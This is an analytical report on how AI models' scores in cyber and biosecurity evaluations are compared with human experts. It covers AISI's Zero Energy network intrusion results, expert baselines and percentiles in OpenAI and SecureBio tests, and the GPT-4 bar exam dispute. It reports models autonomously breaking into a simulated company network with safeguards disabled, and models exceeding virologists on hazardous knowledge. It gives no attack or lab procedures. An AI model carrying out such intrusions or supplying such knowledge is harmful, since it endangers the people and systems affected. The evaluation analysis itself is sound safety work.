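On December 1, 2026, the Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its most difficult simulated company network. Earlier networks, such as The Last Ones, contained a weak route that the designers had planted for the models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

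GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the five hours in the headline was a record and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

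The Institute published the result without a human score or an estimate of how many hours an expert would need. It compared the models with each other and the network with the easier one that Mythos Preview had beaten in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that the Institute had spent five months building the network. Some coverage had compared those five months with the model's five hours, as if people had needed five months to do the same job.

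A human baseline would have added little to the judgement of danger. According to Thesis9, one of OpenAI's criteria for its top cyber risk rating, "Critical", is that a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. A model either does this or doesn't, whatever share of professionals could. The Institute thought its results supported the rating.

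The conditions of the test matter more than any comparison with people. The Institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security staff were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The Institute still regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

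Human attempts would help measure how hard the network itself is. According to Thesis9, the Institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a precise number on the difference. If professional testers typically took two days to get into The Last Ones and two weeks to get into Zero Energy, those times would quantify it. Human attempts would also show whether the models had beaten a network that stops most human attackers or one that a competent team can usually get through.

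Timing people is feasible. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps, the security firm that helped build Zero Energy, advertises simulated networks for comparing models with "human completion rates". At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, two weeks of full-time work would cost $4,800. Ten attempts of that length would cost $48,000, compared with about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs at the median cost.

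The Institute plans to give the next version of the network two starting points, one outside it and one with a foothold inside. Testing a few professionals from each would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in and how much in moving around afterwards. It would also show whether the set-up mistake made the test easier for the models.

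## The average expert, the top scorer and the panel as comparison scores

To compare a model with experts on a test, evaluators have to reduce the experts' scores to one number. The scores of the average expert, the expert at the 80th percentile and the whole panel answering together can easily differ by 20 points, even though all three come from the same answers. OpenAI has used each of them in its system cards and has changed some of the labels over time.

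| Test | o3 card (April 2025) | GPT-5 card (August 2025) | GPT-5.4 card (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 40%, average | 22.1%, "median" | 22.1%, "median" | 31%, 80th percentile |
| ProtocolQA | 42%, median; 54%, consensus | 42%, median; 54%, consensus | 54%, consensus | 54%, "80th percentile" |
| Tacit knowledge | 63%, 80th percentile; 80%, consensus | 63%, 80th percentile; 80%, consensus | 80%, consensus | 80%, consensus |
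| TroubleshootingBench | Not yet in use | 36.4%, 80th percentile | 36.4%, 80th percentile | 36.4%, 80th percentile |

The virology baseline fell from 40% to 22.1% because the format changed. For o3, OpenAI used an early version of SecureBio's test in which the model picked a single answer. SecureBio then recommended the multi-select format, with a slightly different set of questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the new format also separated o3 from the older o1. The two models tied at 59% in the single-answer format, but in the multi-select format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

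A human score from one format is therefore a poor baseline for a model tested in the other. Google DeepMind gave no expert scores in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Reed and colleagues added them. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that on the virology test they had to compare Gemini's single-answer score with the experts' multi-select score. OpenAI's earlier figure of 40% would have been a closer match.

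The 22.1% score comes from 36 virologists. OpenAI called it their median in the GPT-5 card, which also contains a SecureBio table that gives 22.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the mean, as SecureBio does. The mean and median can differ widely on a hard test, as they probably did for the ABC-Bench biologists. If a few virologists did much better than the rest, the true median is below 22.1%.

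For Astra, OpenAI also replaced the mean with the 80th percentile as the comparison score. It used 31% for the 80th percentile, rounded from the 30.8% scored by the virologist at the 78th percentile. This raised the comparison score by about 40%, without any new answers from experts.

The 54% on ProtocolQA is labeled a consensus baseline in three cards and an 80th-percentile score in the fourth. Both labels could be right if the panel's pooled answers scored the same as its fourth- or fifth-best member. Otherwise one label is a mistake, and readers can't tell whether a model that scores 55% has beaten one good scientist or the pooled answers of 19.

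### How OpenAI built its three other tests

FutureHouse built the ProtocolQA questions from common published protocols. It inserted a serious error into each protocol, described the laboratory result that would follow and asked how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave 19 scientists its 108 short-answer versions of the questions. Because the protocols are public, a model may have read the correct versions during training.

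OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, meant to be obscure to outsiders. Neither company has published the questions. Some require knowing the field's researchers or being able to track them down, and others require having tried the procedure. OpenAI defines the 80% consensus as the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Its description of the test does not include the number of experts who took it.

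For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had personally used. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps significantly. Each scientist wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. After independent review there were 52 protocols and 156 questions, and 12 other PhDs answered the questions.

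No whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives 36.4%. Either OpenAI interpolated between two people's scores, not every expert answered every question, or the marking allowed partial credit. The 12 PhDs covered four fields, an average of three people per field.

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 and GPT-5 both scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the expert consensus (80%). On ProtocolQA, one version of o3, which had web access and no training to refuse harmful requests, scored above the median scientist but below the consensus. GPT-5 scored below both.

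For GPT-5.4, OpenAI dropped the individual scores on these two tests and kept only the consensus ones. The card therefore shows that GPT-5.4 scored below the expert consensus on ProtocolQA, but not whether it scored below a typical scientist.

Refusals complicate the newer verdicts. OpenAI trains its models to decline some hazardous questions, so it also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-5.4 beat the tacit-knowledge consensus only on that more generous score. The gap is wider for GPT-6 Astra:

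| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reported that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. It passes two if refusals count as wrong, and all four if refusals count as right and the threshold on ProtocolQA is the old 42% median.

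Astra's tacit-knowledge scores imply that it refused 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 right, which is 86% of the 44 it answered. That is also above the consensus, but the refused questions may have been the hardest, and the experts' score on the 44 that Astra answered isn't public.

OpenAI suspects that models have nearly reached their ceiling on both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, and it is considering retiring them. The ceiling on TroubleshootingBench would be perhaps 65%, which suggests that many of the remaining questions have ambiguous or idiosyncratic answers. An expert who scores 36.4% would then be more than halfway to the best attainable score. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October, along with ProtocolQA and the virology test, in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

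### Why pooled answers score higher

Suppose five specialists take a test with four options per question. On every question, two of them know the answer and three guess. Each specialist knows 40% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, so the average score is 55%.

The panel can also be scored on its most common answer to each question, with ties broken at random. The two who know the answer both choose it. The three guessers outvote them only when all three choose the same wrong option, which happens on 5% of questions. They tie with them on another 28%, when two guessers choose the same wrong option and the third chooses a different wrong one. The panel gets half of those ties wrong, so it scores 81%.

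If all five specialists knew the *same* 40% of the answers and guessed on the rest, each would still average 55%, and so would the panel. Pooling helps only to the extent that the specialists know different things.

Pooling should therefore help a lot on the tacit-knowledge test, because its makers looked for facts that only people who have done a particular job would know. The consensus there scored 17 points above the 80th-percentile expert. On ProtocolQA, which uses well-known protocols, the consensus scored 12 points above the median expert, a smaller gain over an easier comparison. The difference fits the explanation, but the tests also differ in format and probably in panel size.

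Pooling answers by majority vote can lower scores when experts share a misconception. If three of five specialists learned the same outdated rule, they outvote the two who know better, and the panel scores lower than its average member on that question. With short-answer questions, someone also has to decide which differently worded answers agree, and a strict judge would find few agreements, resulting in a low consensus score.

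Consensus baselines also bear on SecureBio's idea that models do well because they have learned from many specialists. A model whose main advantage is breadth should beat individual experts but have more trouble against a panel, which also has breadth. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 and GPT-5 showed this pattern. This is only weak support for the idea, because a model slightly better than a good expert at everything would have produced the same result.

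The virology test can't easily supply stronger evidence, because subspecialty matching leaves few questions with answers from several experts.

### Seven tropical-disease experts, scored four ways

A medical study shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of comparison score. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemini Ultra with seven doctors and public health researchers, all with at least five years of experience. The experts read descriptions of patients and named the most likely disease, first in 52 short-answer questions and then in 153 multiple-choice questions with five options each. They could not look anything up, and the test took about five hours, or less than a minute and a half per question. Each expert earned $500.

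For each set of questions, the researchers kept the five highest-scoring experts and scored them under four rules. The guessing column below shows what five people choosing at random would score on the multiple-choice questions.

| Rule | When the panel gets credit | Score from guessing | Gemini on short answers | Gemini on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | In proportion to the number of experts who are right | 20% | Better | Better |
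| Majority | At least three of the five are right | 6% | Better | No clear difference |
| Any | At least one is right | 67% | Worse | Worse |
| All | All five are right | 0.03% | Better | Better |

The model beat most versions of the panel but lost to "any" on both sets of questions. The short-answer loss is better evidence that the experts together knew more than the model, because short answers are hard to guess. On the multiple-choice questions, five people guessing at random would score 67% under the "any" rule.

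The experts and the model also failed on different diseases. Most experts recognised avian influenza, which Gemini had trouble with, while Gemini identified giardiasis and onchocerciasis, which most experts missed. But both tended to mistake hepatitis E for hepatitis A, and pooling can't correct a shared error.

"Any" measures what a group knows between them, but it is too generous as a comparison because nobody could get that score by consulting the group. A patient who gets five different diagnoses from five doctors still has to work out which is right. TasteVal's best-attempt baseline is a similar standard. "All" is too strict, since the panel can fail a question because one expert was tired.

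The majority rule is also stricter than OpenAI's consensus because it requires three correct answers out of five, whereas two can be enough for the most common answer if the other experts disagree among themselves. The five specialists in the worked example would score 55% under total, 58% under majority, 81% by most common answer, 100% under any and 2% under all. A model at 70% would score above three of these baselines and below two.

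Dropping the two weakest experts raised the panel's average score. It can't have raised the "any" score, because each extra expert is another chance of a right answer, so Gemini might have lost to all seven by more on that measure. The researchers chose the top five by the same answers they then scored, so some of the five were probably lucky as well as good, and the panel would have scored a little lower on new questions. Gemini's wins are more convincing because the selection favoured the panel. Asiedu and colleagues listed the small panel as a limitation. The results describe a 2024 model that scored 61.5% on the short answers.

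### How firm a cut-off from twelve people can be

OpenAI's 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is an estimate of the score that would separate the top fifth of suitable scientists from the rest. The estimate is not very precise because it is based on only twelve people.

Each randomly chosen scientist has an 80% chance of scoring below the true cut-off, the 80th percentile, so the chance that all twelve on the panel do is 0.8¹², or about 7%. In that case, any cut-off calculated from the panel is too low.

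The same reasoning gives a range for *q* without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Put the twelve scores in order. The true cut-off lies between the seventh-lowest and the highest unless either of two things happens:

- All twelve people score below *q*, which has a probability of 6.9%.
- Six or fewer people score below *q*, which has a probability of 1.9%.

The range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest therefore contains the true cut-off about 91% of the time. It covers the entire upper half of the panel.

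OpenAI's cards give only the cut-off, so this example uses invented scores. Suppose the twelve scientists scored 12, 16, 19, 22, 24, 27, 29, 31, 34, 37, 41 and 48%. A common formula for the 80th percentile takes the point four-fifths of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, which is 36.4%. Another standard formula gives 38.6%. The range for the true cut-off runs from 29% to 48%. Without the top scorer, the first formula would give 34%, and with a thirteenth scientist who scored 45%, it would give 39.4%.

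With these scores, Astra's 48.44% would be just above the whole range, so the claim that it beat the 80th percentile would be fairly safe. A model that scored 40% would be above the published threshold but might easily be below the true one.

A panel needs at least 17 people to give a conventional 95% range for the 80th percentile, whatever its members score. Such a range allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and with fewer than 17 people, the chance that everyone falls below the true 80th percentile is more than 2.5%. For the 36 virologists, the range from the 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest would contain the true 80th percentile about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the experts are a random sample of their profession, which no panel recruited by email and personal contact is.

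The top score is an even less stable baseline because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 people scores on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 36 about 2.1. Tripling the panel would make the top score harder to beat, even if the added experts were no better. A bigger panel makes the estimate of the 80th percentile more precise but doesn't keep raising it.

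Models have also passed the top scorer on the virology test. SecureBio reported that a pre-release model scored 52.0%, which put it at the 100th percentile of the human experts. Comparing that model with the average, the 80th percentile or the top score leads to the same conclusion. The choice matters mainly while models are scoring within the human range, which is also when developers most need to know whether a model has reached expert level.

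### Experts and committees on one capability scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to put different kinds of expert on a single scale with AI models. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that compares models even if they never took the same tests. The method assumes that each model has one capability *C* and each test one difficulty *D*. A model's expected score is roughly

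1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak from strong. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

The group collected published human scores, sorted them by kind of person, and used the method to place each category on the scale as if it were another model. The third column below shows the score the formula predicts for each category on an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and an *a* of 1.

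| Category | Capability | Expected score on the imaginary test | Human results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 19% | Paid online workers and others on three general tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 39% | GPQA outsiders, a computer science doctoral student and others |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 63% | Two GPQA expert scores and an estimate for a general knowledge test |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 73% | Teams in a mathematics contest, and agreement among finance experts |
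| Top performer | 4.53 | 93% | One player of a geography test and one mathematics champion |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain expert. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, between the domain expert and the committee. OpenAI found the same order on its tacit-knowledge test, where GPT-5 scored above the 80th-percentile expert and below the consensus.

The human data are too thin to support such precise numbers. Most categories have only two to four scores. The committee's 2.97 depends on two results that measure different things. The first, 35%, is the share of problems that about 40 mathematicians and students, working in teams, collectively solved in four and a half hours, which is a form of "any" scoring. The second, 79.6%, is how often finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a test score. The top performer's 4.53 depends on two individuals. The group also used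 the mathematics champion's score on a whole test as the score for its hardest level, which probably made the champion look stronger than the evidence supports.

The two GPQA expert scores, 81.2% and 69.7%, come from the Diamond questions, a selection that raises experts' scores and lowers outsiders' scores. Outsiders scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The single scale is also a problem. The group left out 8 of 38 tests, mostly common-sense ones, because people find them easy and models have found them hard. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The group's explanation is that ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which count as difficult on a scale built from models' results, while the experts had mostly taken hard scientific tests. The domain expert ranks above the average human in the final table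 partly because the group removed the 8 tests.

A reader objected that it is confusing to say models have passed average people, skilled generalists and domain experts when all of them are still employable. The group replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had done worse than the leading models, but that a model at expert level on a test can't necessarily replace experts at work. None of the human scores in the group's technical and scientific table comes from a hazardous-knowledge test, so the 2.54 doesn't measure virologists or anyone else whose knowledge could help with a weapon.

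The group also extended the trend of the three best models at each date and forecast that models would reach the top performer's level by October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so a forecast that treats GPT-5 as the frontier may well give too late a date. The top performer's level is also uncertain, because testing one more champion could change it.

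## How a percentile is calculated and how uncertain it is

A percentile compares a model's score with each expert's score, so nobody has to choose one score to represent all the experts. The result still depends on how many experts took the test, how many questions each one answered, and who the experts were.

### The calculation

Each virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test answered a different matched subset, so SecureBio couldn't put everyone's scores in one list and see where the model fell. The calculation has four steps:

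1. Take one expert's matched subset and work out the share of questions the expert got right.
2. Run the model several times on the same questions and average its scores. SecureBio runs each model at least ten times.
3. Count the expert as beaten if the model's average is higher.
4. Do this for every expert, then divide the number beaten by the number of experts.

As a formula, with *N* experts,

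*P* = 100 × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *N*,

where *w* is 1 for an expert the model beat and 0 for an expert who beat the model. Here is an invented panel of four:

| Virologist | Questions | Virologist's score | Model's average on the same questions | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 46% | 1 |
| B | 16 | 25% | 31% | 1 |
| C | 8 | 50% | 38% | 0 |
| D | 20 | 15% | 44% | 1 |

The model is at the 75th percentile. This calculation gives its six-point win over B the same weight as its 29-point win over D, and gives the comparison with C, based on eight questions, the same weight as the comparison with D, based on twenty.

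The formula also needs a rule for ties. SecureBio defines the percentile as the share of experts a model outperforms, which taken literally counts a tie as a loss. Statisticians often count a tie as half a win. To see how much this matters, suppose the model and every expert have a 22% chance of answering each question correctly, and each expert answers ten questions.

| Model runs | Ties count as losses | Ties count as half a win |
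|---|---|---|
| One run | 39th percentile | 50th percentile |
| Average of ten runs | 51st percentile | 53rd percentile |

With one run, the model and the expert tie about a fifth of the time. The average of ten runs seldom equals the expert's score exactly, so the tie rule hardly matters. The table assumes that the model's answers vary independently from run to run. If the model gives the same answers every time, averaging ten runs gives the same score as one run.

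None of this matters much for a model near the top of the panel, but it could for one near the middle. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. A different rule for ties might change that date.

### The virology percentiles

SecureBio published an accuracy and a percentile for each of three models. The last column converts each percentile into a number of virologists, out of the 36 whose scores averaged 22.1%.

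| Model | Accuracy on all 322 questions | Percentile on matched subsets | Virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 34 of 36 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st | 29 of 36 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75th | 27 of 36 |

Each of the three percentiles matches a whole number of people out of 36, which is good evidence that the calculation used the whole panel. Gemini's lead of six percentile points over Claude means that it outscored two more virologists than Claude did.

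The accuracy and the percentile in each row come from different questions. o3 scored 43.8%, but it may have scored higher or lower than that on any particular virologist's subset, so its percentile doesn't mean that 94% of virologists scored less than 43.8%. Claude scored 33.6%, but it must have scored 30.8% or less on at least one virologist's subset. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so at least 28 of the 36 scored 30.8% or less. Claude would have beaten all of them if it had scored 33.6% on every subset, but it beat 27.

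Accuracy and percentile can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two areas with equal numbers of questions, every expert scores 30% in their own area, and three-quarters of the experts work in the second area. Model A scores 70% in the first area and 20% in the second, and Model B scores 40% in both. Model A has the higher accuracy, 45% to 40%, but it outscores only the quarter of experts who work in the first area, while Model B outscores all of them.

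If we ignore this mismatch, the three results give a rough idea of how much the virologists' scores vary. On a bell curve, the 94th percentile is 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. o3 reached that percentile by scoring 21.7 points above the virologists' mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. The same calculation gives 17 points from Claude's result and 18 from Gemini's. A bell curve with a mean of 22% and a spread that wide would put a fair number of people below zero, so the real scores must be lopsided, with many low ones and a tail of high ones.

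### The sampling error

The 36 virologists stand in for a larger group, and another 36 would have given a different percentile. The textbook formula for the error in a share puts the 95% interval for 34 out of 36 at 87% to 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true share *p* that would make the observed result unsurprising, and its ends are the two solutions of

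|0.944 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 36).

| Virologists beaten | Reported percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 36 | 75th | 59% to 86% |
| 29 of 36 | 81st | 65% to 90% |
| 34 of 36 | 94th | 82% to 98% |
| 36 of 36 | 100th | 90% to 100% |

All four intervals lie above 50%, so it is fairly safe to say that these models beat most virologists like the ones tested, but the second digit of each percentile means very little.

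Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because both models were compared with the same virologists. A better comparison counts only the virologists whom one model beat and the other didn't. If Gemini beat all 27 virologists that Claude beat and two more, only those two separate the models. Even if the models were equally good, both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance.

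The last row of the table applies to the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% in SecureBio's tests. Even if 8% of all such virologists were better than the model, a panel of 36 would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

SecureBio gives that 52.0% a margin of ±0.3 points, which can only describe how much the score changes from run to run. The test's 322 questions are a sample of the questions virologists could have written, and that alone gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' chart for ABC-Bench gives every model a 95% interval based on ten runs but shows the experts' average as a line with no interval, although the standard error of that average on the DNA-design task was 12 points. Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from the experts, but the charts show only the uncertainty in the models.

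If experts were tested in groups, the panel would have fewer members than if they were tested individually. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio a grant to test experts working together. Thirty-six virologists make only seven groups of five, and a model that beat all seven could still lose to about a third of all comparable groups of virologists.

### Luck on short tests

The Wilson interval doesn't account for luck in each expert's score. A virologist who answers only a few questions can score well or badly by chance, and the percentile calculation treats a lucky virologist as a more skilled one.

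Suppose all the virologists are equally good, with a true ability of 22%, and each answers ten questions. About 95% of them will get four or fewer right, so a model that scores 43.8% on every subset outscores about 95% of the panel. The other 5% have the same ability but got five or more right by luck. If each virologist answers forty questions, luck affects their scores less, and the model outscores more than 99%.

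A real model's score also varies from one subset to the next. Judging by the small run-to-run margin for GPT-5.5, the model probably gets the same questions right each time, so averaging ten runs doesn't remove this variation. The table shows the percentiles that three models with the published accuracies would get against a panel of identical experts, counting ties as losses.

| Model's score | Questions per expert | 43.8% model | 37.6% model | 33.6% model |
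|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on every subset | 10 | 95 | 84 | 84 |
| Same on every subset | 40 | over 99 | 99 | 96 |
| Varies with the questions | 10 | 80 | 70 | 63 |
| Varies with the questions | 20 | 91 | 82 | 74 |
| Varies with the questions | 40 | 98 | 92 | 85 |
| **Published percentiles** | | **94** | **81** | **75** |

If the experts on a panel were identical, each answered twenty questions, and the model's score varied, the resulting percentiles would be within three points of all three published ones. The percentile therefore can't show whether the two virologists who did at least as well as o3 are really better than it or drew questions that suited them.

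Whether luck explains the real results depends on how many questions each virologist answered. The 30.8% score narrows this down, because under exact-match scoring, anyone who answered fewer than 100 questions can score 30.8% only if the number of questions is a multiple of 13, as with four right out of 13 or eight out of 26. If all the experts were equally able, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points on 13 questions and 8 points on 26. The virologist at the 78th percentile was 8.7 points above the average, which on a bell curve implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If 13 questions was typical, luck could account for nearly all of that spread. If 26 was typical, some of the virologists were really better than others.

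There is good reason to expect real differences in skill between the virologists. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a commentary on ABC-Bench, reports that performance varied considerably between individual experts on tasks that took hours. But a test with short subsets can't confirm such differences among the virologists or identify the best of them.

Some experts answer very few questions. On World-Class Biology, the GPT-5.5 version beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions, yet SecureBio's text puts the model at the 100th percentile. SecureBio could have left that expert out, which would be sensible, or the panel could have had at least 200 members, so that the percentile rounded to 100, which is unlikely. Announcing a minimum number of questions per expert in advance would avoid the problem.

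SecureBio could test whether the two virologists who matched or beat o3 are really better by giving each of them another twenty questions from their own specialties. If they were only lucky, their scores would probably fall back towards 22%. Publishing the number of questions behind each expert's score would be easy and would let readers do this section's calculation with the real figures.

### Percentiles, gaps and ratios

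A developer can describe the same two scores in several ways. The next table shows this for o3 on the virology test and for the UK AI Security Institute's claim that the best models score "almost 90% higher" than experts on troubleshooting. The experts scored 44%, so "almost 90% higher" means the models scored about 83%.

| Measure | o3 and virologists | Best models and the Institute's experts |
|---|---|---|
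| Scores | 43.8% and 22.1% | about 83% and 44% |
| Gap | 22 points | 39 points |
| Ratio | 98% higher | almost 90% higher |
| Reduction in errors | 28% | 70% |
| Percentile | 94th | Not given |

o3's lead looks slightly bigger than that of the Institute's models when measured as a ratio of scores, but it is much smaller when measured by the gap in scores or by errors. The ratio makes o3's lead look larger because the virologists' score was so low.

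The expert baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. A model can score at most 127% higher than experts who got 44%, but up to 352% higher than the virologists. On the Institute's image-based task where experts scored highest, at 64%, a perfect score would be only 56% higher. A result "almost 90% higher" is therefore impossible on that task, but would be unremarkable on a test where experts scored as low as the virologists. Readers may also take the 90% for a score or a percentile, particularly since the executive summary of the Institute's report shortens the claim to "up to 90% better than human experts".

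Changing a test's format can change the ratio of a model's score to the human average while barely changing the gap between them. On SecureBio's single-answer version, o3 led the human average by 19 points, or 48%. On the multi-select version, it led by 22 points, or 98%. Judged by the ratio alone, its advantage had doubled. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still used the 40% human average from the single-answer version.

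The expert baseline can also change while the model's score stays the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts Beam's 52% on the virology test 30.9 points above an expert reference of 21.1%. That reference may be a misprint for 22.1% or the experts' score on the text-only questions. Using 21.1% instead of 22.1% raises the ratio of Beam's score to the experts' from 2.4 to 2.5.

Odds ratios cause more confusion because they look like ordinary ratios. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Statistically adjusted accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The two measures are close here because both scores are low, but they differ more at higher scores. The Institute's 83%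 and 44%, for example, give a ratio of 1.9 and an odds ratio of 6.2.

A percentile can't be worked out from any of these measures, because it depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If every expert scored exactly 22%, a model on 23% would be at the 100th percentile. If the experts ranged from 0% to 90%, a model on 44% might be at the 75th. So a small lead over the average expert can give a higher percentile than a large one.

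Once a model outscores every expert, its percentile can't rise any further. The GPT-5.5 version reached the 100th percentile on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests as well, and so had earlier OpenAI models. Its scores on SecureBio's four question sets ranged from 52.0% to 64.7%, so it could still improve a lot without raising its percentile. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring AI's scientific abilities beyond those of all human experts among the field's most pressing problems. Accuracy is a better measure at that stage, at least until mistakes in the answer key make it unreliable.

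### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a percentile concerned GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 for the purpose of the comparison and asked which test-takers GPT-4 had beaten.

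The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The 90% figure seems to have come from an unofficial conversion chart based on the February 2019 exam in Illinois, on which a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. The median February candidate scored about 264 on the converted scale, compared with 282 in July.

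| Reference group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. Compared with candidates who passed, it ranked below the middle, and near the bottom on the essays.

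Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. First-time candidates averaged about 288, and Martínez assumed that their scores followed a bell curve whose width matched New York's pass rate. On that curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, which leaves 69% who pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, including the 31% who fail, so it beat 62 − 31 = 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. This matches the 45th percentile in the paper's table, but the abstract gives the 48th.

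According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who originally scored GPT-4's exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The two sides may agree on the figures, since GPT-4 was near the 90th percentile of the February chart, but they disagree about whom "test-takers" should mean. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argued for first-time candidates, or for those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right, because a reader who hears that a model beat 90% of people on a lawyers' exam will think of lawyers.

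Martínez also found that GPT-4's percentile depended on the prompt. On the multiple-choice half of the exam, GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. That gain of less than nine points moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of candidates who passed. Where many people have similar scores, a small gain in accuracy moves a model ahead of many of them.

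### Whom the virologists represent

The population of bar exam takers is known because examiners record the scores of the tens of thousands of people who take it, and researchers can separate repeat takers from the rest. No such record exists for virologists. SecureBio's 36 are volunteers with at least a year of graduate research, and the 82% to 98% interval for o3 applies to people like them. The claim in AI Frontiers about most virology experts extends the result to a profession that nobody had sampled.

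The panel could be weaker or stronger than the profession as a whole, and the two errors would not affect percentiles equally. If the weakest 12 of the 36 were beginners who shouldn't count as experts, and every model had beaten all of them, removing them would lower o3's percentile from 94% to 92% (22 of 24) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 75% to 63%. Removing weak experts therefore barely changes a very high percentile.

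Missing strong experts distort the percentile more. If 12 senior specialists who could outscore o3 had been too busy to volunteer, adding them would mean o3 outscored 34 of 48 experts, or 71%. Neither the 22.1% average nor the percentile shows whether such people exist. SecureBio could look for them by asking its virologists whom they call when an experiment fails, then paying those people to take the test.

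## What "outperforms most experts" shows about dangerous capability

SecureBio's result for o3 is a warning about mass harm only if four other things are true. The virologists who took the test must resemble virologists in general. A high score must reflect knowledge of the field and not just of those questions. People who get good answers from the model must be able to carry out the work, and they must be able to cause serious harm with it.

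A panel of 36 volunteers leaves a wide margin of error in judging whether the virologists are typical. Researchers know more about the next two assumptions, mostly from 2026 studies of people using AI models, but very little about the last one.

### Whether a high score reflects knowledge of the field

Models have beaten experts on tests written by different people in different formats, so a peculiarity of SecureBio's questions or its exact-match scoring can't explain all the leads. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended troubleshooting questions, the best models scored about 83% and the experts 44%. On OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% and the 80th-percentile scientist 36%.

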